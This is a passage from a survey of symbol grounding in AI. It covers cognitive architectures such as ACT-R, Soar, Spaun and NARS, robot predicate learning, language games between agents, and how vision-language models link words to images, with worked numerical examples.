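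Killian and Sun (2025), in *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, equipped Clarion's lower level with a language model that represents sentences as vectors. Their program slides a window along a text and extracts rules about short sequences of words, which it uses to predict a writer's personality from essays. The experiments were still in progress, and the paper gives no accuracy figures. Using a language model removes the need to design input features by hand, but the symbols in the new rules are still words that people wrote.

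### ACT-R and SAL: a network that supplies the symbols

The psychologist John Anderson developed ACT-R, which stores facts as chunks, small records with labelled slots. A chunk might record that an object is a cup and its place is the cupboard. If-then rules, called productions, match these chunks and act on them. *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026) distinguishes chunks, which hold facts such as "an apple is a kind of fruit", from productions, which carry out operations and choose the next step.

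Each chunk also has a numerical activation that determines how likely and how quickly ACT-R is to retrieve it. Its base level is

*B* = ln Σ_*j* *t_j*^(−0.5),

where *t_j* is the time since the chunk's *j*th use. If the robot used "the cup is in the cupboard" 4 and 25 seconds ago, the sum is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and *B* ≈ −0.36. If it last used "the cup is on the table" 100 seconds ago, the sum is 0.1 and *B* ≈ −2.30. The robot will therefore tend to look in the cupboard. ACT-R adds to this number when the current context is associated with the chunk.

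Activation makes ACT-R much better at predicting human memory, but it does not connect the chunk to a cup, since renaming the token "G17" would leave every activation the same. *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* (2026) describes the contents of a chunk as pointers, which would be meaningless symbols without the associations between them. Those associations lead only to other pointers unless something outside the symbolic memory supplies a link.

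In the SAL project, that link was Leabra, a neural model of the brain that Randall O'Reilly's group developed. Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues (2008), in *SAL*, replaced ACT-R's visual module with a Leabra network that recognises objects in images. They tested the combination in a video-game environment with three rooms:

1. An operator types a command such as "find armor", and ACT-R stores it as a goal.
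2. ACT-R's productions choose a room and an object to inspect, using a record of where the agent has already searched.
3. ACT-R sends the network a picture of the object from the agent's current position.
4. The network returns the name of a category as a symbol.
5. If the symbol matches the goal, the agent picks up the object and returns. Otherwise, it continues the search.

Neither system could have done this alone, since ACT-R could not recognise objects in images and Leabra could not organise a search lasting several minutes. Anderson and Lebiere (2008) report in *Developing a Complete and Effective ACT-R Architecture* that the network named 96% of new images correctly, and 100% when the viewing angles were simpler and the object was exactly centred. There were only three categories, so guessing would have been right a third of the time. They measured this accuracy on the network by itself,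 not during the search. The agent also received the coordinates of the objects and the points it could walk to, so it did not have to recognise doors or obstacles.

The symbol "armor" in the command matched the network's output because the researchers had trained the network with that label. Jilk and colleagues argue that SAL still sheds light on the grounding problem because ACT-R can already learn from instructions, so a person could show the system pictures, name them, and give it new orders involving those objects. This is plausible, but they did not build this capability, and they acknowledge that neither ACT-R nor Leabra explains how symbols arise. They planned to study how new patterns in Leabra could lead to new symbols in ACT-R.

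In the demonstration, ACT-R's goal influenced which object the network received but not how the network processed it. Jilk and colleagues thought it would be more natural to prime the network with the target, so that it could pick out the best match from the whole scene. Taatgen and others had already tried a closer connection in a model of the attentional blink, people's tendency to miss the second of two targets that appear in quick succession. In this model, the network's changing activity fed continuously into ACT-R's control process. The model reproduced the surprising finding that people who exert less control miss fewer targets. *Integrating theories of motor sequencing in the SAL hybrid architecture* (Herd, Szabados and colleagues, 2014) later extended SAL to sequences of movements.

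### Soar: predicates on demand

Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created in the 1980s, started as a purely symbolic system. Lieto and colleagues describe it as strictly following Newell and Simon's hypothesis that symbol processing is sufficient for intelligence. Soar's rules match the contents of a symbolic working memory and propose what to do next. Laird's group later added what Chella and colleagues call a visual imagery module, which stores a scene of objects with shapes and positions in space that the rules can query.

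Suppose the household robot's scene contains a cup and a table. The cup's base and the tabletop are both 75 cm above the floor, and the cup lies within the table's edges when viewed from above. Nothing in working memory yet relates the two objects. A rule for deciding where to put a saucer triggers a check of above(cup, table). The spatial module compares the heights and outlines and adds the predicate to working memory.

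Computing predicates on demand avoids storing a large number of facts. Among 20 objects there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs, so ten spatial relations would give 3,800 possible facts. Most would be useless, and many would change whenever something moved. A predicate computed on demand also describes the current scene, whereas a stored above(cup, table) stays in memory after someone has taken the cup away.

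The rules can also add imaginary objects to the scene. Before moving the cup to a shelf, the robot can place a copy of it there and check whether the copy overlaps a jug. Samuel Wintermute, a member of Laird's group, used this ability in 2010 in agents that learned to play Atari games such as Frogger II. An agent projected where things would be after each possible move, then computed simple predicates from the predicted scene, such as whether two objects would touch. Wintermute showed that learning from these predicates could work better than learning from simple predicates of the current scene, because the latter often omit what matters for the next move.

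In Soar, the symbolic level determines which perceptual facts are represented as symbols, and the scene determines whether they are true. This gives a relation such as "above" a much firmer connection to the world than Harnad's "&" gave to "stripes on a horse". But programmers write the procedure that computes "above", and another system must identify the object as a cup before the rule can use that name. The Atari experiments tested whether the predicates helped with learning and provide little evidence about recognising objects.

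Recent work on Soar and ACT-R is more about writing rules than about perception. *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses language models to generate Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) studies how well language models translate models written for the two architectures. Such tools could save programmers a lot of work, but the symbols in a generated rule still depend on the architecture's perceptual system to connect them to objects.

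### Spaun: binding compressed images

The three architectures above represent symbols and perceptions in different formats, so they have to convert one into the other. Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo tried to remove most of this difference in Spaun, a simulated brain of 2.5 million neurons that it presented in 2012. Spaun has one eye that receives 28-by-28-pixel images and an arm that writes its answers.

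Spaun uses a hierarchy of neural layers to compress the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to 50 numbers. Eliasmith calls this short vector a semantic pointer, because it stands for a richer pattern and the system can recover part of that pattern's detail from it. When Spaun copies a digit, it uses the compressed image to reproduce the style of the handwriting. For tasks that depend only on which digit was written, it converts the pointer into a 512-number vector for the concept, such as "four".

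Spaun combines these vectors by circular convolution. For two vectors with *n* numbers each, the result is

(*a* ⊛ *b*)_*k* = Σ_*j* *a_j* *b_(k−j)*,

where positions wrap round, so that the one before the first is the last. The result has the same length as its inputs, whereas the tensor product of two vectors has *n*² numbers.

The robot's above(cup, table) can illustrate this with four numbers per vector. Let

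- cup = (2, 1, 0, 0) and table = (0, 1, 2, 0)
- upper = (½, ½, ½, −½) and lower = (−½, ½, ½, ½)

Binding the cup to the upper role gives (0.5, 1.5, 1.5, −0.5), and binding the table to the lower role gives (1.5, 0.5, −0.5, 1.5). Their sum, (2, 2, 1, 1), represents the whole relation. If the cup were under the table, the sum would be different.

To find what is on top, the system reverses the order of every number after the first in "upper", which gives (½, −½, ½, ½), and convolves this with the sum. The result, (2, 1, 1, 2), is the vector for "cup" plus noise from the table. The system then multiplies this result number by number with each known vector and adds up the products. The total is 5 for "cup" and 3 for "table", so the system replaces the noisy result with "cup". With vectors of 512 numbers, the noise is usually much less similar to any known vector, so several pairs can share one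 sum.

Spaun performs eight tasks without any change to the model between them. It copies digits, recognises them, learns which of several choices gives the most reward, remembers lists, counts, answers questions about lists, finds simple patterns in strings of digits, and completes puzzles like those in intelligence tests. It recognised about 94% of handwritten digits, compared with about 98% for people. On the puzzles, it scored about 88% after an adjustment for guessing, and university students scored 89% on similar problems. In a typical puzzle, the rows "1, 11, 111" and "4, 44, 444" are followed by "5, 55" and a missing entry. Spaun estimates the vector that transforms each entry into the next and applies it to the last entry shown. It forgets the middle of a list more often than the ends, as people do.

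These results show that a single kind of representation can support recognition, memory and simple reasoning in one system, but they show less about where symbols come from. Spaun recognises only digits and a few characters that specify the task. Its designers constructed the concept vectors so that binding "one" to a fixed "add one" vector gives "two". Spaun gets from a compressed image to a concept by classifying the image into categories that people selected. The vectors for roles such as "first in the list" do not come from images.

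McCoy and colleagues, who are outside Eliasmith's group, found the strongest recent support for this way of combining vectors, a tensor-product structure in language models. Circular convolution is a compressed form of the tensor product, so Spaun's way of combining representations seems plausible, whatever one thinks of its source of concepts.

### NARS: meaning as experience

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), which the AI researcher Pei Wang has developed since the 1990s, has no separate grounding layer. Under Wang's "experience-grounded semantics", a term's meaning is the system's experience with it, which consists of all the relations to other terms that NARS has received or inferred. Wang rejects the approach of standard logic, in which an interpreter assigns each symbol an object and a statement is true if it fits the objects. That approach makes a grounding layer seem necessary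 because a machine needs someone or something to make the assignment. Renaming "cup" as "G17" would still change nothing, but Wang does not see this as an objection because the meaning never depended on the name.

Truth is also relative to experience. NARS attaches two numbers to every statement. If *w* is the amount of evidence and *w*⁺ the part that supports the statement, they are

frequency = *w*⁺ / *w* and confidence = *w* / (*w* + 1).

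Suppose the robot has dropped four cups and three broke. The statement "cups are breakable" then has a frequency of 3/4 = 0.75 and a confidence of 4/5 = 0.8. If the robot also believes "mugs are cups" with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, it can infer that mugs are breakable. The frequency of this conclusion is the product of the two frequencies, 0.75, and its confidence is the product of both frequencies and both confidences, 1 × 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.54. If the robot then drops six plastic cups and none breaks, the frequency of "cups are breakable" falls to 3/10 = 0.3 and its confidence rises to 10/11 ≈ 0.91. In Wang's terms, this also changes the meaning of "cup".

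This account explains how meaning can be intrinsic to a system and can change without a programmer's intervention. It also treats sensory and verbal experience alike. A NARS system with a camera would relate "cup" to its visual input, while one that received only sentences would relate it only to other words. Wang accepts that the two would mean different things by "cup", and that neither would mean exactly what people do.

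Critics can object that purely verbal experience grounds nothing, because a NARS system that receives only sentences is like Harnad's learner with a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Relations between terms may also fit more than one set of objects, as with the swapped 0 and 1 in the exclusive-or task. Wang can reply that nothing in such a system's experience distinguishes the two readings, so there is no further fact about what its terms mean. That reply is consistent, but it gives up reference. A person who asks a robot for a cup wants a particular kind of object, and a network of sentences that fits bowls equally well does not determine which kind the robot should bring.

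Adding a camera answers much of this objection, but something still has to convert the images into terms. When Patrick Hammer and colleagues applied a version of NARS to street cameras, a neural object detector supplied the labels. In practice, then, the system had a grounding layer, although Wang's theory has no special place for one.

Robert Johansson and colleagues have tested NARS with methods from the psychology of learning. In a 2024 study, NARS reached 100% accuracy on a simple task of learning which of two stimuli led to a reward, and it adapted when the researchers switched which stimulus was rewarded. In 2025, Johansson, Hammer and Tony Lofthouse trained it to choose stimuli according to cues that meant "same" or "opposite". After learning that two stimuli were each the opposite of a third, it treated the two as the same without having been taught this directly. These experiments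 are good evidence that NARS can learn relations between symbols from little experience, but they don't show how it would learn to recognise the stimuli, because each one reached the system as a ready-made token.

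## Symbols learned through action and through communication

A robot's sensors produce numbers, not the ready-made tokens that NARS received. The builders of the early robot Shakey wrote the links between numbers and tokens by hand. Later researchers have let robots learn these links from the results of their own actions or from exchanging words with other robots.

### Shakey, and robots without symbols

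Luc Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, cites Shakey, a robot built by SRI International in the late 1960s and early 1970s, as one that could already use symbols about the world. When told to go to the next room and approach a big pyramid in the corner, Shakey interpreted the sentence using a model of its surroundings, made a plan and carried it out. Its planner, STRIPS, represented each action by the predicates that must hold beforehand and those the action makes true or false. Planners still use this format.

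Shakey's words referred to the right things, at least in its few rooms, but Steels accepts the criticism that the meanings came from people. Nils Nilsson and Shakey's other designers had decided what counts as a pyramid or as big, and had programmed the procedures that tied those words to sensor data. By the late 1970s, researchers had also found that such procedures worked only if they were extremely complicated and specific to one domain, so the field turned to machine learning.

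Around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks drew a more radical conclusion, the physical grounding hypothesis, which holds that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world. He connected sensors closely to motors, without a central symbolic model between them. Steels gives the example of a wheeled robot that slows its left wheel in proportion to the reflection that its right-hand infrared sensor picks up. Suppose the sensor's reading *s* runs from 0 to 1, the right wheel moves at 20 cm per second, and the left wheel at 20 − 10*s*. A wall on the right that gives a reading of 0.8 slows the left wheel to 12 cm per second, so the robot veers left, away from the wall. The robot does this without a token for "obstacle" that would need grounding.

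Brooks's approach works when the right response depends only on what the robot senses at that moment. But if someone asks the household robot for a cup in the next room, the robot needs an internal state that stands for a cup it cannot see. Steels therefore recommends combining Brooks's approach with the use of symbols. His own robots avoid obstacles in Brooks's way and use symbols to communicate.

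### Keeping a symbol on the same object

The predicate "cup" applies to any cup, but a robot that has to bring back the cup it just put down needs a symbol for that particular cup. Silvia Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti, who described this problem around 2000, use the term "anchoring" for creating and maintaining the connection between a symbol, such as cup-1, and the sensor data that come from the same physical object. An anchor combines the symbol, the latest sensor data and an estimate of the object's properties, such as its colour and position. The program finds an object that fits the symbol's description, updates the estimate while the object stays in view, and searches for the object again after it goes out of view.

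Suppose cup-1 and cup-2 are identical white cups, 40 and 70 cm from the left end of a shelf. The robot turns away, and when it looks back it detects cups at 45 and 72 cm. If the cups kept their order, they moved by 5 and 2 cm. If they changed places, they moved by 32 and 25 cm. The program therefore attaches cup-1 to the cup at 45 cm. If someone swapped the cups while the robot was turned away, both symbols now refer to the wrong cup. To avoid this error, the robot would need to have seen the swap or to find a distinguishing mark, such as a chipped rim. A better cup detector would not help, because both objects are cups.

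### Predicates from what a skill needs and changes

Anchoring relies on predicates such as "white" and "cup", which designers usually supply. In *From Skills to Symbols* (2018), George Konidaris, Leslie Kaelbling and Tomás Lozano-Pérez proposed that a robot could derive its predicates from its skills, short behaviours such as turning a key. To judge whether a sequence of skills will work, the robot must know which states each skill can start from and which states it leads to. Konidaris and colleagues proved that symbols for these sets of states are necessary and sufficient for evaluating plans made of the skills.

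Suppose a robot is in a locked room with a key on a hook. It measures its position *x* in a corridor-shaped space where the door is at 8 metres, the distance *d* between the key and its gripper, and the length *b* of bolt that sticks out of the door. It tries each of its three skills from many states, records what happens, and trains classifiers on the results:

| Skill | Works if | Effect |
|---|---|---|
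| Fetch the key | A: *x* < 8 m | B becomes true |
| Turn the key in the lock | B: *d* < 1 cm | C becomes true |
| Go through the door | C: *b* < 0.2 cm | A becomes false |

At the start A is true, and B and C are false. The goal is to make A false. Only going through the door does this, and that action requires C. Only turning the key makes C true, and turning it requires B. Only fetching the key makes B true, and fetching it requires A, which is already true. The planner therefore finds the sequence of fetching the key, turning it and going through the door by working with the tokens alone, while the classifiers connect the tokens to the sensors. Nobody told the robot that B means "holding the key". The key's colour gets no predicate, because no skill depends on it.

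Real skills are less reliable. If fetching the key leaves it anywhere between 0 and 1.25 cm from the gripper's centre, with every distance equally likely, B holds after only 80% of attempts. Konidaris and colleagues therefore extended the method from sets of states to probability distributions, which let the planner estimate a plan's chance of success. They also built a robot that learned symbols for a manipulation task from point clouds, map locations and joint angles, and then used those symbols to plan.

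In this method, the robot's success or failure with the door determines whether B applies, so nobody has to label the sensor data. But people still supplied the robot's skills, and those skills limit its vocabulary. A robot that cannot pour or drink has no reason to learn a predicate for whether a cup is full. Taddeo and Floridi's own proposal, action-based semantics, also starts from an agent's actions.

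### Predicates proposed by vision-language models

People who give a robot orders need its predicates to match their words, and a classifier learned from skills may not match any word. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, take the candidates from a vision-language model, a network that receives images and text and responds in text. Their program, pix2pred, works as follows:

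1. People provide a few demonstrations, with images from before and after each skill.
2. The model proposes statements about the images, such as OnTop(apple, table), and the program replaces the particular objects with variables.
3. The model judges whether each predicate holds in each image.
4. A search adds predicates one at a time, keeping those that best help a planner to account for the demonstrations.
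5. In a new situation, the model judges the selected predicates and the planner looks for a sequence of skills that reaches the goal.

The search is essential because the model usually proposes more than 100 predicates, and planning with all of them failed completely. In a simulated burger kitchen, the program selected the predicate HandEmpty. About half the test tasks began with something already in the robot's hand, which never happened in the demonstrations. The planner could first put the object down, whereas a vision-language model that planned directly from the images tried to pick up something else.

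Athalye and colleagues also tested pix2pred on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, with new objects, rooms and goals. After six demonstrations of clearing and wiping tables, pix2pred produced a correct plan in all 15 trials, and the model that planned directly did so in 11. After ten demonstrations of operating a juicer, pix2pred produced a correct plan in 10 trials and the other model in 5. The trials were few, and the results count correct plans instead of completed tasks.

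All the failures in the real rooms happened because the model misjudged a predicate in a new image. If it wrongly judges that the juicer is open, even a perfect planner will produce a bad plan. People also had to describe every object in words that singled it out, such as "blue mop", so they did part of the anchoring by hand.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, train classifiers for the predicates instead of relying on a model's judgement. Their system, UniPred, uses a language model only to propose how each skill changes a predicate: *t* = 1 if it becomes true, −1 if it becomes false and 0 if it stays the same. For "the hand is holding something", *t* should be 1 for picking up a toy, −1 for putting it in a box and 0 for pushing the box. Where a skill changes the predicate, training pushes the classifier's output towards

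(1 − *t*)/2 before the skill and (1 + *t*)/2 after it.

The classifier should therefore go from 0 to 1 when the robot picks up a toy and from 1 to 0 when it puts the toy away. Training penalises any change in the output where *t* = 0, and nobody has to label the images.

This procedure also detects wrong proposals. Suppose the language model proposes that pushing the box makes the hand hold something. The image taken after the push must then be labeled "holding", but if the robot picks up a toy next, the same image must also be labeled "not holding". No classifier can assign both labels, so the error stays high. UniPred reports the error to the language model, which proposes something else. In four simulated domains, UniPred solved 25.0% of the held-out tasks on average with a single round of proposals, compared with 94.2% with the full procedure.

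Wang and colleagues then compared systems that plan from photographs of real scenes. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks for which each one found a workable plan:

| System | Cleaning a table | Retrieving objects from clutter |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92.0 | 98.0 |
| pix2pred, given correct predicates and some correct labels | 73.3 | 87.3 |
| pix2pred, given correct predicates | 33.3 | 18.0 |
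| GPT-4o planning directly from the images | 4.0 | 14.7 |

Without help, pix2pred did not find a workable set of predicates for these scenes. Supplying the right predicates was not enough, because GPT-4o often misjudged whether they were true of an image. Most of the difficulty was therefore in connecting predicates to images rather than in thinking of them. UniPred had an advantage because its classifiers were trained on 20 demonstrations from each setting, while GPT-4o had no such training.

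The researchers also ran the plans on a robot arm, awarding 1 point for success on the first attempt, 1/2 on the second and 1/3 on the third. Each of the two settings had ten tasks, half of them training tasks. UniPred averaged 0.777 and 0.867 in them, and a person choosing each next skill for the same robot scored 0.872 and 0.950. ACT, a method that learns to turn images directly into motor commands, scored 0 in both. It had only 20 demonstrations to learn from, so its failure is weak evidence about models trained on large collections of robot data.

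### Comparison with models that output motor commands

Vision-language-action models are a stronger competitor. They turn camera images and an instruction into motor commands, and developers train them on large numbers of robot demonstrations before adapting them to a task. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared one of them, π0, with a symbolic planner on a version of the Towers of Hanoi in which a simulated robot had to move a stack of blocks from one area to another without putting a larger block on a smaller one.

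The planner's predicates came from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves, in which people labelled how one arrangement leads to another. A program inferred the rules from these transitions, and the robot learned the movements from the same demonstrations. None of these demonstrations showed a complete solution, whereas half of the 300 used to train π0 did. With three blocks, the planner succeeded 95% of the time and the better of two versions of π0 succeeded 34% of the time. With four blocks, which neither system had trained on, the planner succeeded 78% of the time and π0 never succeeded. According to Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, the planning system took 34 minutes to train and π0 took more than a day and a half.

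A puzzle with exact rules suits a planner especially well. One version of π0 failed with four blocks even though it received step-by-step instructions from a correct plan, so part of the gap must come from how the model carried out individual moves rather than from a lack of symbolic planning.

Long sequences of actions do not always require explicit symbols. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a vision-language-action model's average success rate on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, from 48.9% to 99.0%, and its success rate on the benchmark's long tasks from 17.3% to 97.6%. The model practised on the same benchmark, so these scores are weaker evidence of how it would perform on new tasks.

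Adding a symbolic plan to such a model seems to help moderately in unfamiliar conditions. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks an instruction into a sequence of simple actions and uses a pointer that moves along the sequence as the robot works. On LIBERO-Plus, which was held out from training, this system succeeded 51.8% of the time, compared with 45.4% for the model it was built on. On a real robot, success rose from 40% to 60%.

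*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) separates perception from planning more strictly. A vision-language model explores a simulated home and records the relevant predicates, and a planner chooses only actions whose conditions hold. The system solved more than 90% of tasks in two simulated environments, and its smallest version did much better than a larger model that chose actions directly from images. Symbolic planning makes the system's reasoning reliable but does not prevent errors in perception. The remaining failures came mainly from recording the state of the home incorrectly, as with pix2pred on Spot.

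The two approaches may also differ less than they appear to. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, probed the model OpenVLA for information about object properties, relations and the progress of actions, to connect it to a cognitive architecture. If a probe can read above(cup, table) from such a model, engineers could monitor the robot's actions symbolically without replacing the model. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it to choose its movements.

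### The colour guessing game

In most of these systems, the words come from people. Luc Steels wanted robots to invent their own words and to work out what the words should distinguish. Steels and Belpaeme (2005) tested the idea in *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language*, using simulated agents that start with no words or colour categories. The colours are measurements of light reflected from 1,269 standard colour chips.

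An agent represents each colour as a point with three coordinates, for lightness, red against green, and yellow against blue. A category consists of one or more units, each centred on a point. A unit's response to a colour at distance *D* from its centre is *e*^(−*D*²/200), which is 1 at the centre, about 0.61 at a distance of 10 and about 0.14 at a distance of 20. The category's response is the weighted sum of its units' responses, and the agent assigns each colour to the category that responds most strongly.

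Two agents play each game, one as speaker and one as hearer. Both receive the same few colours, typically four:

1. The speaker receives one of the colours as its topic, which the hearer does not know.
2. The speaker categorises all the colours and checks whether the topic's category applies to any of the others. If it does, the game fails and the speaker adjusts its categories, for example by creating one centred on the topic.
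3. If the category applies only to the topic, the speaker utters the word with the highest score for that category. If it has no word for it, it combines random syllables into one, such as "wabado", with a score of 0.5.
4. The hearer looks up the category with the highest score for that word and points to the colour that fits the category best. If the word is new to the hearer, the speaker points to the topic, and the hearer links the word to a category that distinguishes the topic from the other colours.
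5. If the hearer points to the topic, both agents raise the score of the link they used by 0.1 and lower the scores of competing links by 0.1. If the hearer points to another colour, both lower the score by 0.1, and the speaker reveals the topic.

A speaker with one category for all blues needs a finer distinction when its topic is a dark blue next to a light blue, because the category applies to both. It would not need one if the other colours were red, yellow and green. The agents thus learn only the distinctions that their games require.

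The scores let a group settle on common words without central control. If a hearer links both "wabado" and "bolima" to one category with a score of 0.5 each, one successful game with "wabado" raises its score to 0.6 and lowers the score of "bolima" to 0.4. The agent will now say "wabado" when it speaks, which gives other agents more chances to succeed with that word. Success also strengthens the category behind the word, so the agents' categories and words develop together.

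### Results with and without language

Steels and Belpaeme also ran a version without words, in which each agent only had to distinguish the topic from the other colours. Agents in both versions learned to make this distinction almost every time. In the version with words, the hearer pointed to the right colour in up to 90% of games, compared with 25% for random guessing among four colours.

The researchers then measured how far apart two agents' sets of categories were, with 0 meaning identical sets. They compared agents from the same population of ten and agents from populations that had never met:

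| | Same population | Different populations |
|---|---|---|
| Without language | 9.22–9.83 | 10.14–11.25 |
| With language | 0.30–0.55 | 3.83–6.08 |

The drop from over 9 to about 0.4 within a population overstates the effect of language. Agents from populations that had never met also differed less with language than without it, although they could not have coordinated their categories. Steels and Belpaeme note that the measure tends to fall when agents have more categories, which may account for part of the drop. Comparing differences within and between populations under the same condition avoids most of this problem. Without language, agents from the same population differed nearly as much as agents from different populations, but with language they differed only about a tenth as much. This is good evidence that the game coordinated their categories.

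Evolution and the uneven distribution of colours in the environment could also make agents' categories similar. When agents inherited their categories and the most successful agents reproduced, each population came to share a set of categories without using language. But these populations took about 20 generations to adapt to new colours, while agents that learned took about two dozen games. Colours from photographs of natural and urban scenes, which are not evenly distributed, made independent learners' categories more alike but did not make them match. Steels and Belpaeme sampled pixels at random, so the colours of objects that matter to an agent could have a larger effect.

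The researchers also occasionally replaced an agent with one that knew nothing. The newcomer learned the existing words, and communication remained successful. It broke down only when replacements came too quickly.

### Does the game solve the grounding problem?

Steels argues that in supervised learning the meanings still come from people, however well the robot learns to apply the words, because people choose the examples and supply words from an existing language. In the guessing game, agents develop the categories and words themselves. They create a category because they need it to distinguish a topic, connect it to their sensors, and agree on a name for it. Steels takes their success in the game as the objective test, since agents without coordinated categories and words would succeed only by chance.

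He is right that the agents differ from Shakey and from Harnad's networks, which needed correct names. The agents develop their own distinctions, but the designers still chose the colour coordinates, the learning rules and the game itself, and they decided that success in the game matters.

Harnad raises different objections in *Language and the game of life* (2005), a reply to the colour experiments. He argues that colour is an unrepresentative category because it has few dimensions and people's biology largely determines how they divide it. The game also only requires agents to discriminate, picking out the speaker's colour from those in view, whereas categorising a thing means identifying it on its own. And if both agents can see the colour, pointing would be enough, without language.

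For Harnad, the main use of language is to combine words into descriptions, so that people can learn about things that are not present, as in his example of the zebra. An agent in the colour game can say "wabado", but it cannot use the word to define another one. The game therefore produces grounded names but not a symbol system in Harnad's sense. The ability to combine symbols is his most important point, so Steels's claim of a solution is too strong if it rests on the colour game alone. Steels also reports experiments in which robots developed words for spatial relations and ways to mark whose point of view they were using, and these partly answer this objection.

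Harnad's doubt that human ancestors ever faced such a task is less damaging, because Steels and Belpaeme set out to design communicating robots, not to explain how language evolved. He also objects that real categories come from the consequences of mistakes, such as eating a poisonous mushroom. The game does correct mistakes, but its own rules define what counts as one. *Learning Color Words Is Slow* (2005) argues that children learn colour words much more slowly than the agents do. It suggests that learners who compare many situations in which they hear a word match the evidence better.

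### Agreeing on names without being told the answer

Tadahiro Taniguchi and colleagues have developed a naming game in which nobody reveals whether a guess was right. Two agents attend to the same object, each through its own sensors. The speaker proposes a name, and the hearer decides whether to adopt it in place of its current name. If *l* is what the hearer perceives, *w* its current name and *w′* the proposed one, it accepts the proposal with probability

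min(1, P(*l* | *w′*) / P(*l* | *w*)).

Suppose the hearer calls an object "bolima" and the speaker proposes "wabado". If the hearer's model gives its perception of the object a probability of 0.5 under "bolima" and 0.2 under "wabado", the hearer accepts the new name 40% of the time. If the probabilities were reversed, the hearer would always accept it.

The rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for drawing samples from a probability distribution. Let *s* be what the speaker perceives. A single learner with access to both agents' sensors would choose names in proportion to P(*w*) P(*s* | *w*) P(*l* | *w*), but the speaker can propose names only in proportion to P(*w*) P(*s* | *w*). When the algorithm corrects for this difference, the speaker's terms cancel and leave the ratio above, which the hearer can calculate from its own perception. With the models held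 fixed, the agents' names come to follow the same distribution as the single learner's, although neither agent has access to the other's sensors or internal states. In a 2023 experiment with pairs of people, this rule predicted when participants accepted a partner's name better than a constant probability of acceptance did.

In 2024 Taniguchi extended the idea to language in general with the collective predictive coding hypothesis, which holds that a society's language summarises what its members perceive. The basic game still produces one name per object, so Harnad's point about combining words applies to it too. In 2025 Taniguchi's group had two vision-language models play a version of the game with whole captions. Captions can describe relations and new combinations, but these models had already learned their words from human-produced text and images, so unlike Steels's agents they did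 not have to invent a language.

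## How language and vision-language models connect words to the world

Developers build vision-language models, such as the two in Taniguchi's naming game, by training one network on images and another on text. They then join the networks by training them to match pictures with captions, by feeding pictures into the language model as if they were words, or both. They do not give the models a conceptual space or a list of predicates.

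### Matching pictures with captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known model trained by matching. Its image network and its text network output vectors of the same length. Training takes a batch of *N* pictures with their captions and scores every combination of picture and caption:

*s_ij* = (*u_i* · *t_j*) / τ,

where *u_i* is the vector for picture *i* and *t_j* the vector for caption *j*, both scaled to length 1. The learned number τ controls how strongly small differences count. The loss is

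−(1/2*N*) Σ_*i* [ log( exp(*s_ii*) / Σ_*j* exp(*s_ij*) ) + log( exp(*s_ii*) / Σ_*j* exp(*s_ji*) ) ].

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for picture *i*, and the second is the probability it gives to the right picture for caption *i*. Researchers call this contrastive training because it raises the scores of true pairs and lowers the scores of all other pairs.

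Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a cup and one of a dog. The cup photograph scores 4 with "a cup on a table" and 2 with "a dog on a lawn", so the right caption gets a probability of *e*⁴ / (*e*⁴ + *e*²) ≈ 0.88. If training moves the scores to 5 and 1, the probability rises to 0.98. Training on the 400 million pairs that OpenAI collected brings the text vector for "cup" close to the image vectors of cups. Harnad's networks also needed someone to supply the right names, but people had already written these captions for other purposes.

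The contrastive loss only requires the model to pick the right caption from those in the batch, so the features it needs depend on the other captions, just as the features that identify a category in Harnad's scheme depend on the alternatives. If no other caption in the batch reads "a table on a cup", the model can match a picture of a cup on a table to its caption by detecting a cup and a table and ignoring their arrangement. Contrastive training therefore encourages a model to learn what is in a picture much more than how the parts are related.

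### Pictures as input to a language model

A language model converts each word, or piece of a word, into a vector before processing it. To add pictures, developers take the patch embeddings *v_i* from a vision network and train a small network *g* to convert them into vectors of the same length as the word vectors. In the LLaVA models, *g* has two layers. The language model receives the results ahead of the text, and training minimises the usual loss for predicting the next word:

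−Σ_*t* log P(*w_t* | *g*(*v*₁), …, *g*(*v_M*), *w*₁, …, *w_(t−1)*).

If the caption is "a cup on a table", the "a" before "cup" gives almost no clue to the next word, so the model can predict "cup" reliably only by using the image patches.

This conversion can be simple. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained one linear projection between a vision transformer and a language model without changing either network. The combined system could caption images and answer questions about them. A linear projection can rotate and stretch a space, but it cannot separate cups from bowls if the vision network has mixed them together. Most of the structure must therefore already have existed in the two networks.

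### Two tokens for every word

These methods connect words to pictures, but they do not show which part of the network makes the connection. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* by training small language models from scratch on CHILDES. This collection of transcribed conversations with children includes notes on what is happening, such as a dog barking.

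Every word had two tokens, one for the notes about the environment and one for speech. The model received "book" in a note and "book" in speech as two different numbers, which at the start were no more connected than the numbers for "book" and "dog". Any link had to come from training, which consisted only of predicting the next token.

In one test, a note records that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The researchers measured the surprisal of the speech token "book", *s*(*w* | *c*) = −log P(*w* | *c*), which is high when the model gives the word *w* a low probability in context *c*. They then replaced the environment token "book" with another noun, such as "toy", and measured the surprisal of the speech token "book" again. For a noun *v*, the grounding information gain is

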